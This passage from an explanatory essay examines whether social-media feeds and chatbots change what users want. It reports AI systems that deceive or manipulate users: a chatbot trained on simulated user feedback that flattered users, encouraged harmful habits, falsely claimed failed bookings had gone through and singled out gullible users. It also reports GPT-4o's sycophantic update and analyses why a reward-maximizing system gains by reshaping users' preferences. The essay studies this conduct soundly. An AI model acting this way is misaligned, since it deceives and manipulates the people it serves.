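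Some users of the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic feed before, since it was the default. If the algorithmic feed's effects on opinion last for years, these users should already have shown those effects, and switching them back to it should have changed little. But X had changed owners the previous year, and its algorithm may have changed too. Some of the news stories were also new, so people may not yet have formed firm opinions about them.

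### How both results can be true

An experiment that removes a feed can't reveal a lasting change the feed has already made. The table shows how often three hypothetical people pick a hostile post when each chooses repeatedly from the same mixed selection.

| User | At sign-up | After a year of the personalized feed | After another month on a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 6% | 6% | 6% |
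| Esha | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Farid | 2% | 6% | 3% |

Researchers who start measuring after the first year will see no change in Dev or Esha, although the feed has tripled Esha's appetite for hostile posts. They will see a change only in Farid, because his fades. Kalra's experiment could therefore detect a shift that wears off within a month, like the one in the earlier toy model of a feed that follows an adapting user. The results give no clear sign of such a shift, but they also can't show whether most TipTop users are like Dev or like Esha.

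Switching a feed *on* can reveal a change as it happens, and may have done so on X, so a lasting change there doesn't contradict the stable behavior on TipTop. TipTop's users also rarely follow one another, so a random feed replaces almost everything they see, whereas X users who switch off the algorithm still follow the accounts it led them to follow. Gauthier and colleagues point out that political polarization fell in a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether and so also lost the accounts they followed.

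A user's list of followed accounts can stay changed without a lasting change in taste, because the list is a stored setting. Someone might follow an activist on a whim in July and still see the posts in September only because they never unfollowed. To test whether their taste had changed, researchers could clear the list and see whether the person followed the same kind of account again, or offer everyone the same posts to choose from.

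Political opinions don't measure appetite for intensity either, because either can change without the other. A person can come to think less of Ukraine's president, for example, without wanting angrier posts. The accounts people followed come closer to measuring appetite, since activists may well be more strident than newspapers. But X's algorithm promoted liberal and conservative activists about equally, and people who switched to it followed more conservative activists but not more liberal ones. That pattern looks more like persuasion than escalation, because a general taste for strident politics should have led people to follow more activists on both sides, or at least on their own side, whether liberal or conservative.

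### Bots with a real person's history

The X experiment also doesn't show whether a recommender keeps pushing people who follow it toward the extremes. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this on YouTube with bots, whose tastes can't change. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, four bots at a time logged in and watched the same 60 videos from one real person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation in the sidebar. The researchers repeated this with the histories of 125 people, 93 of whom watched a lot of far-right video.

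The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. The gap did not change as the bots watched more videos. This is good evidence against the claim that the system tends to supply stronger content, at least for political video on YouTube since its recommender changed in 2019. It is less direct evidence about intensity, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each channel by its politics and gave every video on a channel the same score.

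It also can't show where the real people's tastes came from, because a bot that starts with the history of someone like Esha starts after any changes to her tastes have already happened.

A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube stops recommending far-right videos after a user stops watching them. Bots watched 30 or 120 far-right videos, then switched to videos from a moderate user's viewing history. In both cases, far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after 120 far-right videos, and still showed a few at the end of the experiment.

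YouTube's sidebar therefore adapts quickly to people who change what they watch. If someone is still watching far-right videos months later, their own taste or habit is a better explanation than recommendations based on their past viewing. But on the short-video platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, the recommender's learning seemed to explain why a temporary campaign had a lasting effect on people's feeds.

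*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which nearly 9,000 participants watched real videos on a website built to resemble YouTube. The researchers manipulated the site's recommendations to create "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes". This had limited effects on participants' political opinions.

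According to the Computational Social Science Lab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, people watched for an average of only 23 minutes. That is long enough to show that slanted recommendations don't quickly convert people, but much too short to rule out slow change. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), also warned that academic experiments can in practice detect only effects above a certain size. If each session shifted opinions by a hundredth of a standard deviation, even an experiment with 9,000 people could not reliably detect it. Over a hundred sessions, such shifts could add up to a large change, or they could fade between sessions and produce no lasting change.

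### Hiding and reordering hostile posts

Researchers can also leave the recommender running and alter its output with a browser extension. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used one to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Users whose feeds were filtered spent less time on these sites and more on others, and their own posts became less toxic.

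The users may have written milder posts because they had changed, or only because they saw fewer insults to answer. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to bring the toxic posts back and see whether the users stayed polite.

The drop in time spent shows that toxic posts hold people's attention, but not that people value them. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that toxic content makes people curious. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) adds that some toxic posts drew people in but lowered their welfare. These findings fit the view that feeds exploit impulses more than they change tastes.

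William Brady and colleagues are more optimistic about milder feeds. They tested two feeds on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, before and after the 2024 American election. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* (2026), the feed that ranked posts by engagement amplified moral and emotional content. Brady told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research in *Detox for Social Media* (2026) that limiting the influence of a few extreme users can make a feed less toxic while the experience stays "comparable, and in some respects, better". His view needn't conflict with the shorter visits that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found, since people may spend less time on a feed they like just as much.

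In another experiment, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed the order of posts on X for a week during the same election campaign. They moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and up for others. Matthias Becker's *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem* reports that this changed how participants felt about the opposing party by 2 to 2.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, which is comparable to several years of change in long-running American surveys. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people who saw more of the hostile posts felt angrier and sadder, and that people who saw fewer spent less time on X.

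The comparison with several years of change may mislead, because that change lasted from week to week, while the experiment measured feelings at the end of one unusual week. Feelings in this experiment also moved in both directions, unlike opinions in the seven-week experiment. If a week of milder posts can make people feel warmer toward their opponents, their hostility probably depends partly on what they have seen recently, and it might return just as fast. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautioned that the effects were short-term and came from the most heated phase of an election.

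A six-month test of alternative rankings could show whether such effects build up or fade. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes one in which browser extensions gave nearly ten thousand volunteers either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative added news from varied sources, another replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and a third favored posts with support across party lines and pushed toxic ones down. These rankings were meant to encourage kinder responses, so the test was not designed to measure appetite for intensity. To help show whether changes in that appetite last, the researchers would need to return everyone to the same ordinary feed afterward and compare what they chose.

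### Replies and provocation on X

In August 2026 several outlets reported that X learns what makes its users angry and shows them more of it. They were reporting on *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 715 American users about 19 personal values, such as tolerance and humility, and collected posts from their algorithmic feeds and from the accounts they followed. The accounts people followed tended to reflect their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values.

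The researchers trace this to replies. People mostly liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but often replied to posts they didn't. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies were only 6.8 percent of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on what X showed people next. That fits X's published 2023 formula, which weighted replies heavily. The paper describes "runaway feedback loops" that are stronger for Democrats.

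The loop may well exist, but it is in how the software selects posts. A person who argues with every infuriating post in both January and June hasn't changed, even if the feed supplies ten times as many in June. Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational. The researchers collected the data in September and October 2024, so they couldn't have tracked a slow change in anyone's tastes. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the senior author, Michael Bernstein, says platforms mistake angry engagement for a desire to see more.

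X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave some evidence for this account when responding to the study. Bier said that the software's prediction of replies was the largest cause of provocative posts. X had recently multiplied that prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and Bier said this had reduced provocative posts by an order of magnitude. If that is right, the scoring formula caused most of the provocation, because users can't have lost nine tenths of their appetite for it in a few weeks.

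An audit of Twitter's feed from before these changes supports the same conclusion. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that ranking by engagement amplified emotional posts that attacked the other political side, and that users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. The ranking made what people saw more intense, whether or not they had come to want it. This supports the claim that training can favor stronger content, but conflicts with what Hosseinmardi and colleagues found on YouTube, perhaps because people can argue more easily on Twitter than on YouTube.

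### Whether anyone has tested escalation directly

None of these experiments tested whether a feed makes people choose more intense content from the same options. They measured political opinions, followed accounts, time spent, and how much hostile material people saw or shared. Even the toxicity studies mostly sort posts into toxic and not toxic, so they would miss someone who moved from rude posts to vicious ones.

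A few studies come closer to testing for lasting change. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports experiments in which hundreds of people used rankings that updated in response to their behavior, a form of feedback that most experiments leave out. But a popularity ranking can drift toward the extremes just because people with strong views are more active. Suppose 10 of 100 users love the most extreme item and click it five times each, while the other 90 click once each, split evenly among nine mild items. The extreme item rises to the top with 50 clicks, against 10 for each mild one, even though nobody's taste has changed.

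Facebook (2021) studied exposure to problematic content, which is closer to intensity. In a simulation, users with some initial interest in such content became increasingly likely to receive it, even when it was rare at first. The company also ran a live experiment on a large video recommender, ranking videos with borderline nudity lower for people who had seen many of them. Both studies concern what the recommender supplies. Showing people fewer of these videos can test whether they then watch less, but not whether the earlier videos had made them want more.

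A direct test could use the same-menu design described earlier, including the break before retesting, but with new users and clips graded by intensity. The control group's feed could still match each person's interests, because people use a purely random feed much less, as they did on TipTop, but it would give everyone the same mix of mild and intense clips.

Kalra's data could support part of such a test. For almost eleven months, the users with random feeds drew from the same pool of posts. If personalization had been sustaining an appetite for hostile posts, these users should have shared gradually milder posts from it, as long as those who remained were comparable with those who left. Kalra has so far analyzed only the first month of sharing, though a survey of more than 8,000 users after the experiment found no difference in political attitudes. The data can't show how an appetite for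 hostile posts forms, because the experiment excluded everyone who joined the app after it began.

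## Do chatbots change what their users want?

Kalra could only study people who already used the app, but chatbot researchers can give people a new chatbot and record their reactions from the first conversation.

A feed can only choose among posts that other people wrote, but a chatbot writes its own replies, and training can gradually make them friendlier or more flattering. This is the closest chatbot equivalent to a feed showing stronger content. The worry is that training models on approval teaches them to please users, that users get used to being pleased, and that they then want more of it. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

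### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes replies, each reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict human approval. If people approve of flattery, the chatbot can become more flattering even if nobody intended it.

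*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this in simulation, with language models playing the users. A chatbot trained on their feedback learned to agree with users' political views, encourage harmful habits and claim that failed bookings had gone through. When only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded encouragement of harmful habits, the chatbot learned to recognize them and behaved normally with everyone else. These users were fairly easy to spot because their background information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

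A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

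Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company released it. Four days later, OpenAI began withdrawing it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The episode was also too short to show whether users' tastes changed.

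An experiment at Meta comes closer to isolating the effect of user approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how strongly training rewarded replies that users were likely to mark with a heart. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
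|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28 percent increase means about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful, but it also started ending conversations too early, because users often give a heart to a friendly farewell. Training for approval can therefore produce different behavior from training to maximize time spent, which would do little to encourage farewells.

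Training on approval doesn't always have such a clear effect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated, looking for ones where the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, or make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. But when the researchers used a standard reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the model neither strongly favored nor strongly discouraged such behavior. A reward model trained to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness may partly offset the effect of users' ratings.

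Other experiments confirm that many people like flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6 percent of participants chose a flattering chatbot over a neutral one and a challenging one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who got flattering replies said they were more likely to use the chatbot again. This preference explains why training on approval produces flattery, but people may have liked flattery just as much before they used a chatbot.

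### A trial that varied a chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues tested whether users change by keeping each person's chatbot the same and following the person over time. Between people, they varied how much the chatbot sought a relationship, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings, talking about itself and showing a personal interest in the user.

The researchers controlled this with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. From thousands of pairs of warm and formal replies, the researchers trained a vector v, a direction in those numbers that makes replies warmer. They then added a multiple of it while the model, Llama-3.1-70B, was writing:

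new internal state = old internal state + λv.

At λ = 1 the chatbot is at its warmest, at −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as usual. Written instructions could also make a chatbot warmer, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different manner, chatbots following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. Steered chatbots, at slightly stronger settings than the trial used, shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

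The main group began with 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five settings, from −1 to 1. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants in this group talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A second group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

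### Users got used to warmth

After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. Kirk and colleagues call this habituation, but habituation explains less than half of it. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first,

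11 − (19 × 0.17) − (19 × 0.19) = 11 − 3.2 − 3.6 = 4.2.

People tired slightly of the warm chatbots and grew to like the cold ones, much as the mere exposure effect would predict. The gap in helpfulness ratings between warm and cold chatbots did not change in the same way, which suggests that people weren't simply tiring of the study. But a habituated response should recover after a rest, and the trial had no break longer than a weekend, so the decline in liking for the warm chatbots could also reflect a lasting loss of interest.

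People liked the chatbot most at a moderate warmth setting, around 0.5, and liked the warmest version less. This is evidence against the simplest form of escalation, in which stronger is always more attractive. The researchers compare the drop in appeal to the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human.

The trial's result doesn't rule out the kind of escalation in the earlier toy model, where the most engaging intensity rises as the user adapts. In that model, a user whose content never got stronger would also lose interest in it. Everyone in the trial kept the same setting for the whole month, so nobody could choose a warmer one.

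### Signs that users came to want more

Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Their ratings rose by about 1.9 points a week on average. They rose about 0.9 points a week faster with warm chatbots than with cold ones, a difference that was only just statistically significant. But participants' sense that the chatbot understood them declined, and declined faster with the warm ones.

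The increase in sadness came mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose both the chatbot and a daily routine that paid £12 an hour. Losing the pay can't explain the difference between warm and cold chatbots, since everyone received the same rate, but it could explain some of the increase that all groups shared.

The best evidence that people came to want more comes from participants' ratings, at the start and end of the month, of how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in the future. People who had used warm chatbots scored 5.8 points higher at the end than those who had used cold ones, after adjustment for their first rating. Discussing personal matters instead of policy added 7.5 points. In the single-session group, neither difference was statistically significant a month later, so the effect seems to depend on repeated use.

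Part of the 5.8-point difference between the two kinds of chatbot may come from cold chatbots putting people off. People in the four-week group did report higher intentions than those who had a single session, which suggests that demand really rose. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to these two groups, so the comparison can't establish cause. Intentions may also differ from behavior, and the trial did not follow people afterward to see what they used.

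The researchers included one test of behavior. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent of the four-week group did. Kirk and colleagues describe this group as twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had only one session, but that figure is an odds ratio. It implies that about 28 percent of the single-session group said goodbye, so the four-week group was about 1.6 times as likely to do so. Overall, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm chatbots than to cold ones, so politeness or curiosity may explain many of the goodbyes.

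The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, measuring wanting by sadness at the end of each week. They classed 23 percent as showing signs of dependency, because these people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This sounds alarming, but the method counts even tiny changes. Liking fell in 41 percent of people and wanting rose in 68 percent. If the two changes had nothing to do with each other, the overlap would be

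0.41 × 0.68 = 0.28, or 28 percent.

Wanting more while liking less was somewhat rarer than expected by chance, because wanting and liking usually rose or fell together. The comparison between groups is more informative. Warm chatbots produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, compared with cold ones. Warm chatbots that discussed personal matters produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with cold ones that discussed policy.

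### Whether other trials agree

Other trials measured whether people used a chatbot more, or kept using it once they were free to stop, and their results are less worrying. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to a companion chatbot and others played word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 22 percent of the chatbot group said they had continued at some point, compared with 62 percent of the word-game group. Only 6 of the 65 people in the chatbot group were still using it. The groups were small, and word games may be unusually easy to keep up, but most people evidently did not develop a lasting need for the chatbot.

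*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, through text, a neutral voice mode or a more emotionally engaging one. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and hardly changed over the month. However, a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), notes that participants received $100 for completing the study, and many may have done little more than it required.

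People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after adjusting for how they had felt at the start. But they chose how much to use it, so growing loneliness may have led to heavier use.

Researchers assigned the engaging voice at random, which makes it a fairer test. People used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, yet they reported less dependence than text users with the same usage. This seems to conflict with the results for warm chatbots in the British trial. But comparing people with equal usage misses any dependence the voice causes by getting people to talk longer, and voice differs from text in more than warmth.

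In a shorter trial, *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot on five consecutive days about their relationships. Instead of losing interest, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, found it more useful and told it more about themselves. Closeness grew at about the same rate whether or not the chatbot used personal information about them. By the end, people also found it more acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot.

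These results could be consistent with the loss of interest over four weeks, because liking often rises with repetition before it falls, and five days may capture only the rise. But everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so the results can't show how much attitudes would have changed without one.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters and other personas, for a year on average. Those who used the app more intensively at the start later relied on it more for companionship, even after adjusting for their earlier reliance. Among the 331 people who were still using the app, the number who described it as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217.

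That increase doesn't include people who stopped using the app. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, only 439 answered the second, and 108 of those had quit. The increase compares the same 331 remaining users at both times, so it can't come only from less interested users leaving. But the people who quit may have moved in the opposite direction, so the increase doesn't show that appetite grew among users as a whole.

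### Wanting without benefit

Kirk and colleagues did not find that chatbots improved users' lives, which would have been a benign explanation for growing demand. After four weeks, people who had used warm chatbots did not differ measurably from those who had used cold ones in emotional health (anxiety, depression and general wellbeing), loneliness or social contact. The margin of error for emotional health was only 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a month of warmth had at most a very small effect on it. Warm chatbots did lift people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones, but this benefit faded over the month.

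This fits the view that habits and cravings change more than tastes, since demand grew while enjoyment did not, and there was no visible benefit. But the participants came from the general population and talked for only a few minutes a day, so the results may not apply to people who are very lonely or who talk to a companion chatbot for hours.

Wellbeing studies that use other comparisons have mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness chatbot did better than students without one, and another in which texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a person. A chatbot may therefore help people who would otherwise have nobody to talk to but still be a poor replacement for a friend.

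Taking chatbots away tests their effect more directly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants and used a browser extension to block them. Compared with people assigned to stop for one day, those assigned to stop for 14 days became less lonely and more sociable. The study included only people willing to quit for $40 a week, so it probably missed those most attached to their chatbots. Comparing participants' chatbot use before and after the break would help measure how much they still wanted it.

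### When the model and its users both change

No study described here examines a chatbot and its users changing together, which could happen if a company keeps retraining its chatbot on users' ratings. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, training changed the model, but the users' tastes were fixed. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found changes in users, but it didn't retrain the model in response.

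The British trial suggests that ratings from experienced users would still favor warmth, though less than ratings from new users, because warm chatbots kept a small lead after four weeks. The researchers also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as the trial's chatbot at λ = 0.28, while the most appealing setting was about 0.5. Training on approval could therefore make chatbots somewhat warmer, but the pressure should ease as they approach that level.

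Escalation would continue only if the most appealing level of warmth rose as people got used to it. To test this, researchers could have everyone try all five settings after four weeks and choose one to keep. If people who had used warm chatbots chose warmer settings than people who had used cold ones, the chatbots would have changed what they wanted. If both groups chose a warmth setting of about 0.5, using the chatbots would have changed how people felt about their own chatbot but not how much warmth they preferred.

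## What follows for learning rewards from behavior

A company that retrains a chatbot on users' ratings assumes that those ratings show what people want, and companies that run feeds assume the same about clicks. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. But if exposure to content changes how people respond to it, one person's choices can reveal several conflicting preferences. A system trained on those choices may learn the wrong preference, or may score higher by changing what the person wants.

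### How developers infer a reward from choices

To infer a reward, developers start from a rule about how people choose and work backward. The usual rule is the one in the earlier method for estimating preference shifts from logs, where β measures how consistently people choose what they value most. If a person choosing between clips A and B picks A a share p of the time, the rule implies

reward of A − reward of B = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p)).

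If the person picks each clip half the time, the clips have equal rewards. Chatbot developers use the same rule to train a reward model, but people choose between two replies instead of two clips.

The calculation works only if the person's preferences stay the same while the data come in. We also need to know how preferences lead to choices before we can treat a choice as evidence of a preference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that someone who always picks what they want can behave exactly like someone with the opposite preferences who always picks what they don't want. We can't tell the two apart from behavior alone, and favoring the simpler explanation doesn't help.

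Some researchers are relaxing these assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still finding out which actions bring reward, but it still assumes a single underlying reward function. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) estimates how much viewers like a film genre from how often they have chosen it before, but leaves changing preferences to future work.

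### One viewer, several rewards

Suppose Gita often chooses between a violent clip and a mild one. In her first week on a feed, she picks the violent clip 20 percent of the time, and six months later, 70 percent. But when she chooses clips for the following weekend, she picks it only 10 percent of the time. With β at 1, these invented figures give very different rewards.

| Data | Picks violent clip | Reward of violent clip minus mild clip |
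|---|---|---|
| First week | 20% | −1.4 |
| After six months | 70% | +0.8 |
| After six months, choosing for the weekend | 10% | −2.2 |
| First week and six months pooled | 45% | −0.2 |

A system trained on the first week's data would show Gita mostly mild clips, and one trained on later data would show her violent ones. Pooling the data would make her seem almost indifferent between the two, though she never was. Similarly, a reward model trained on first conversations would overstate the appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots, because their appeal declined over a month in the British trial.

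Habituation can also make choices a poor guide to preferences. If Gita picks a comedy because she has had enough fights for now, the rule will count this as a dislike of fights. If she is so habituated that no clip affects her much, her choices will approach an even split, and she will seem not to care what she watches. A habit, by contrast, can look like a strong preference. If she taps the first clip in the row 95 percent of the time and it is always the same one, the rule gives that clip a reward 2.9 higher than the other's, even if she has no preference between them.

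One remedy is to let the reward depend on what the viewer has watched recently. A seventh fight clip can then have a lower reward than the first without any change in Gita's preferences. This works for the part of habituation that recovers after a rest. To measure how much recovers, the developer needs data with breaks and repeated tests, which ordinary logs rarely contain. If some of the change lasts, the developer still has to decide whether the system should serve Gita's earlier preferences or her later ones.

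### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a framework for that decision. Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem by its states, its actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues allow many reward functions and let the system's actions determine which one the person has. Their model has five parts:

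- S, the possible states of the world, such as what is on the screen.
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person, which include preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T, the probabilities of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.
- R_θ, a reward function for each cognitive state θ, which gives the score that a person in that state would assign to any step.

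Carroll and colleagues call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. The reward function a person has in one cognitive state can also score steps that happen while they are in another. For example, a sober person can judge what others should do for them if they ever become addicted. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

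They say a system influences a person if the person's reward functions develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition includes side effects as well as changes that raise the system's score.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores seeing conspiracy theories −100 and inaction 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores seeing more of them 100 and inaction −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original state.

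Suppose training scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Over H steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and inaction earns 10H.

| Steps | Constant influence | Inaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing the person yields more total reward when the system plans at least three steps ahead. A feed trained by reinforcement learning on clicks works roughly this way, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person can change from one reward function to another but not back. If the changed person yields a higher average reward per step, influence is optimal once the system plans far enough ahead, because any one-time loss of reward eventually becomes negligible.

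Bob's case differs from habituation because he becomes more rewarding to serve, whereas a habituated viewer responds less. A long-horizon system would therefore have a reason to avoid habituating its users, perhaps by varying what it shows. In the earlier toy model of a feed that follows its user, escalation left engagement unchanged, so a system would gain nothing by causing it. Habituation creates an influence incentive only if it leads to something else that increases the system's reward, such as a stronger habit of returning.

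Real-time reward also depends on comparing scores from different versions of a person. Suppose someone scores inaction 5 and influence 0, but after being influenced scores inaction 25 and influence 20. Three steps of inaction earn 15, while two steps of influence followed by one of inaction earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system would influence the person even though both versions prefer inaction, just because the influenced version gives everything higher scores.

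### Scoring by the starting preferences

One alternative is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. This initial reward protects Bob if he begins with his original preferences, because the system then earns the most reward by leaving him alone.

But if he begins as a conspiracy theorist, the system does best by keeping him one. If something else changed his mind, the system would try to change it back. Retraining on his current preferences may not help, because by then he would ask for more of the same. Similarly, if Gita joined a feed during a month when she wanted only violent clips, a system that used this objective could keep showing her violent clips for years.

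Optimizing for the reward function a person starts with can also lead a system to change that person's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to become a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every day at −10.

### Eight possible objectives

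Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, and each of them either permits bad influence or forbids too much.

| Objective | How it scores or limits the system | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Preferences at each moment | Favors turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | Preferences at the end | Favors the same change, even over one step |
| Initial reward | Preferences at the start | Can lock in a poor starting preference |
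| Natural shifts reward | Preferences the person would have had without the system | Can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, with no influence on how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current preferences, next step only | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers choose | Designers must know which set is right |
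| ParetoUD | Every version of the person must do at least as well as under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward is appealing because people are often better judges of an experience once it is over, but it ignores any objections they had at the start. In a single step, showing Bob a conspiracy theory earns 100, because he has become a conspiracy theorist by the time he scores it, while inaction earns 10. Training a chatbot on people's judgments of finished replies is somewhat similar, because the chatbot can earn a better judgment by flattering or persuading the judge.

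The natural shifts reward lets people's preferences develop but gives the system no credit for changing them. It fails in Derek's case because he would have kept his ambition without the system. It also doesn't reward the system for helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway, which is the main purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, avoids that by allowing any influence that every version of the person would accept. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. But a single objection rules out an action. Gita's first-week self would probably object to being regularly shown violent clips, and a music listener's former self might also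 object to jazz.

One of the examples suggests that no formula will solve this. Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she is exercising, she scores nudges at 100 and wants them even for times when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, so any objective that uses only the scores must treat the two alike. If it favors nudging Diana, it also favors turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. To treat them differently, someone has to judge that exercise is a better influence than conspiracy theories.

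Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people manage to help friends whose wants change even though they haven't settled the theory. That seems right, but a friend can see the whole situation, which is much more information than a feed gets from data that is mainly clicks.

### Shorter horizons

A simpler remedy is to plan less far ahead. A system that planned only one step ahead would not influence Bob, because it would count the loss of 100 and none of the later gains. It also wouldn't have time for influence that takes many steps.

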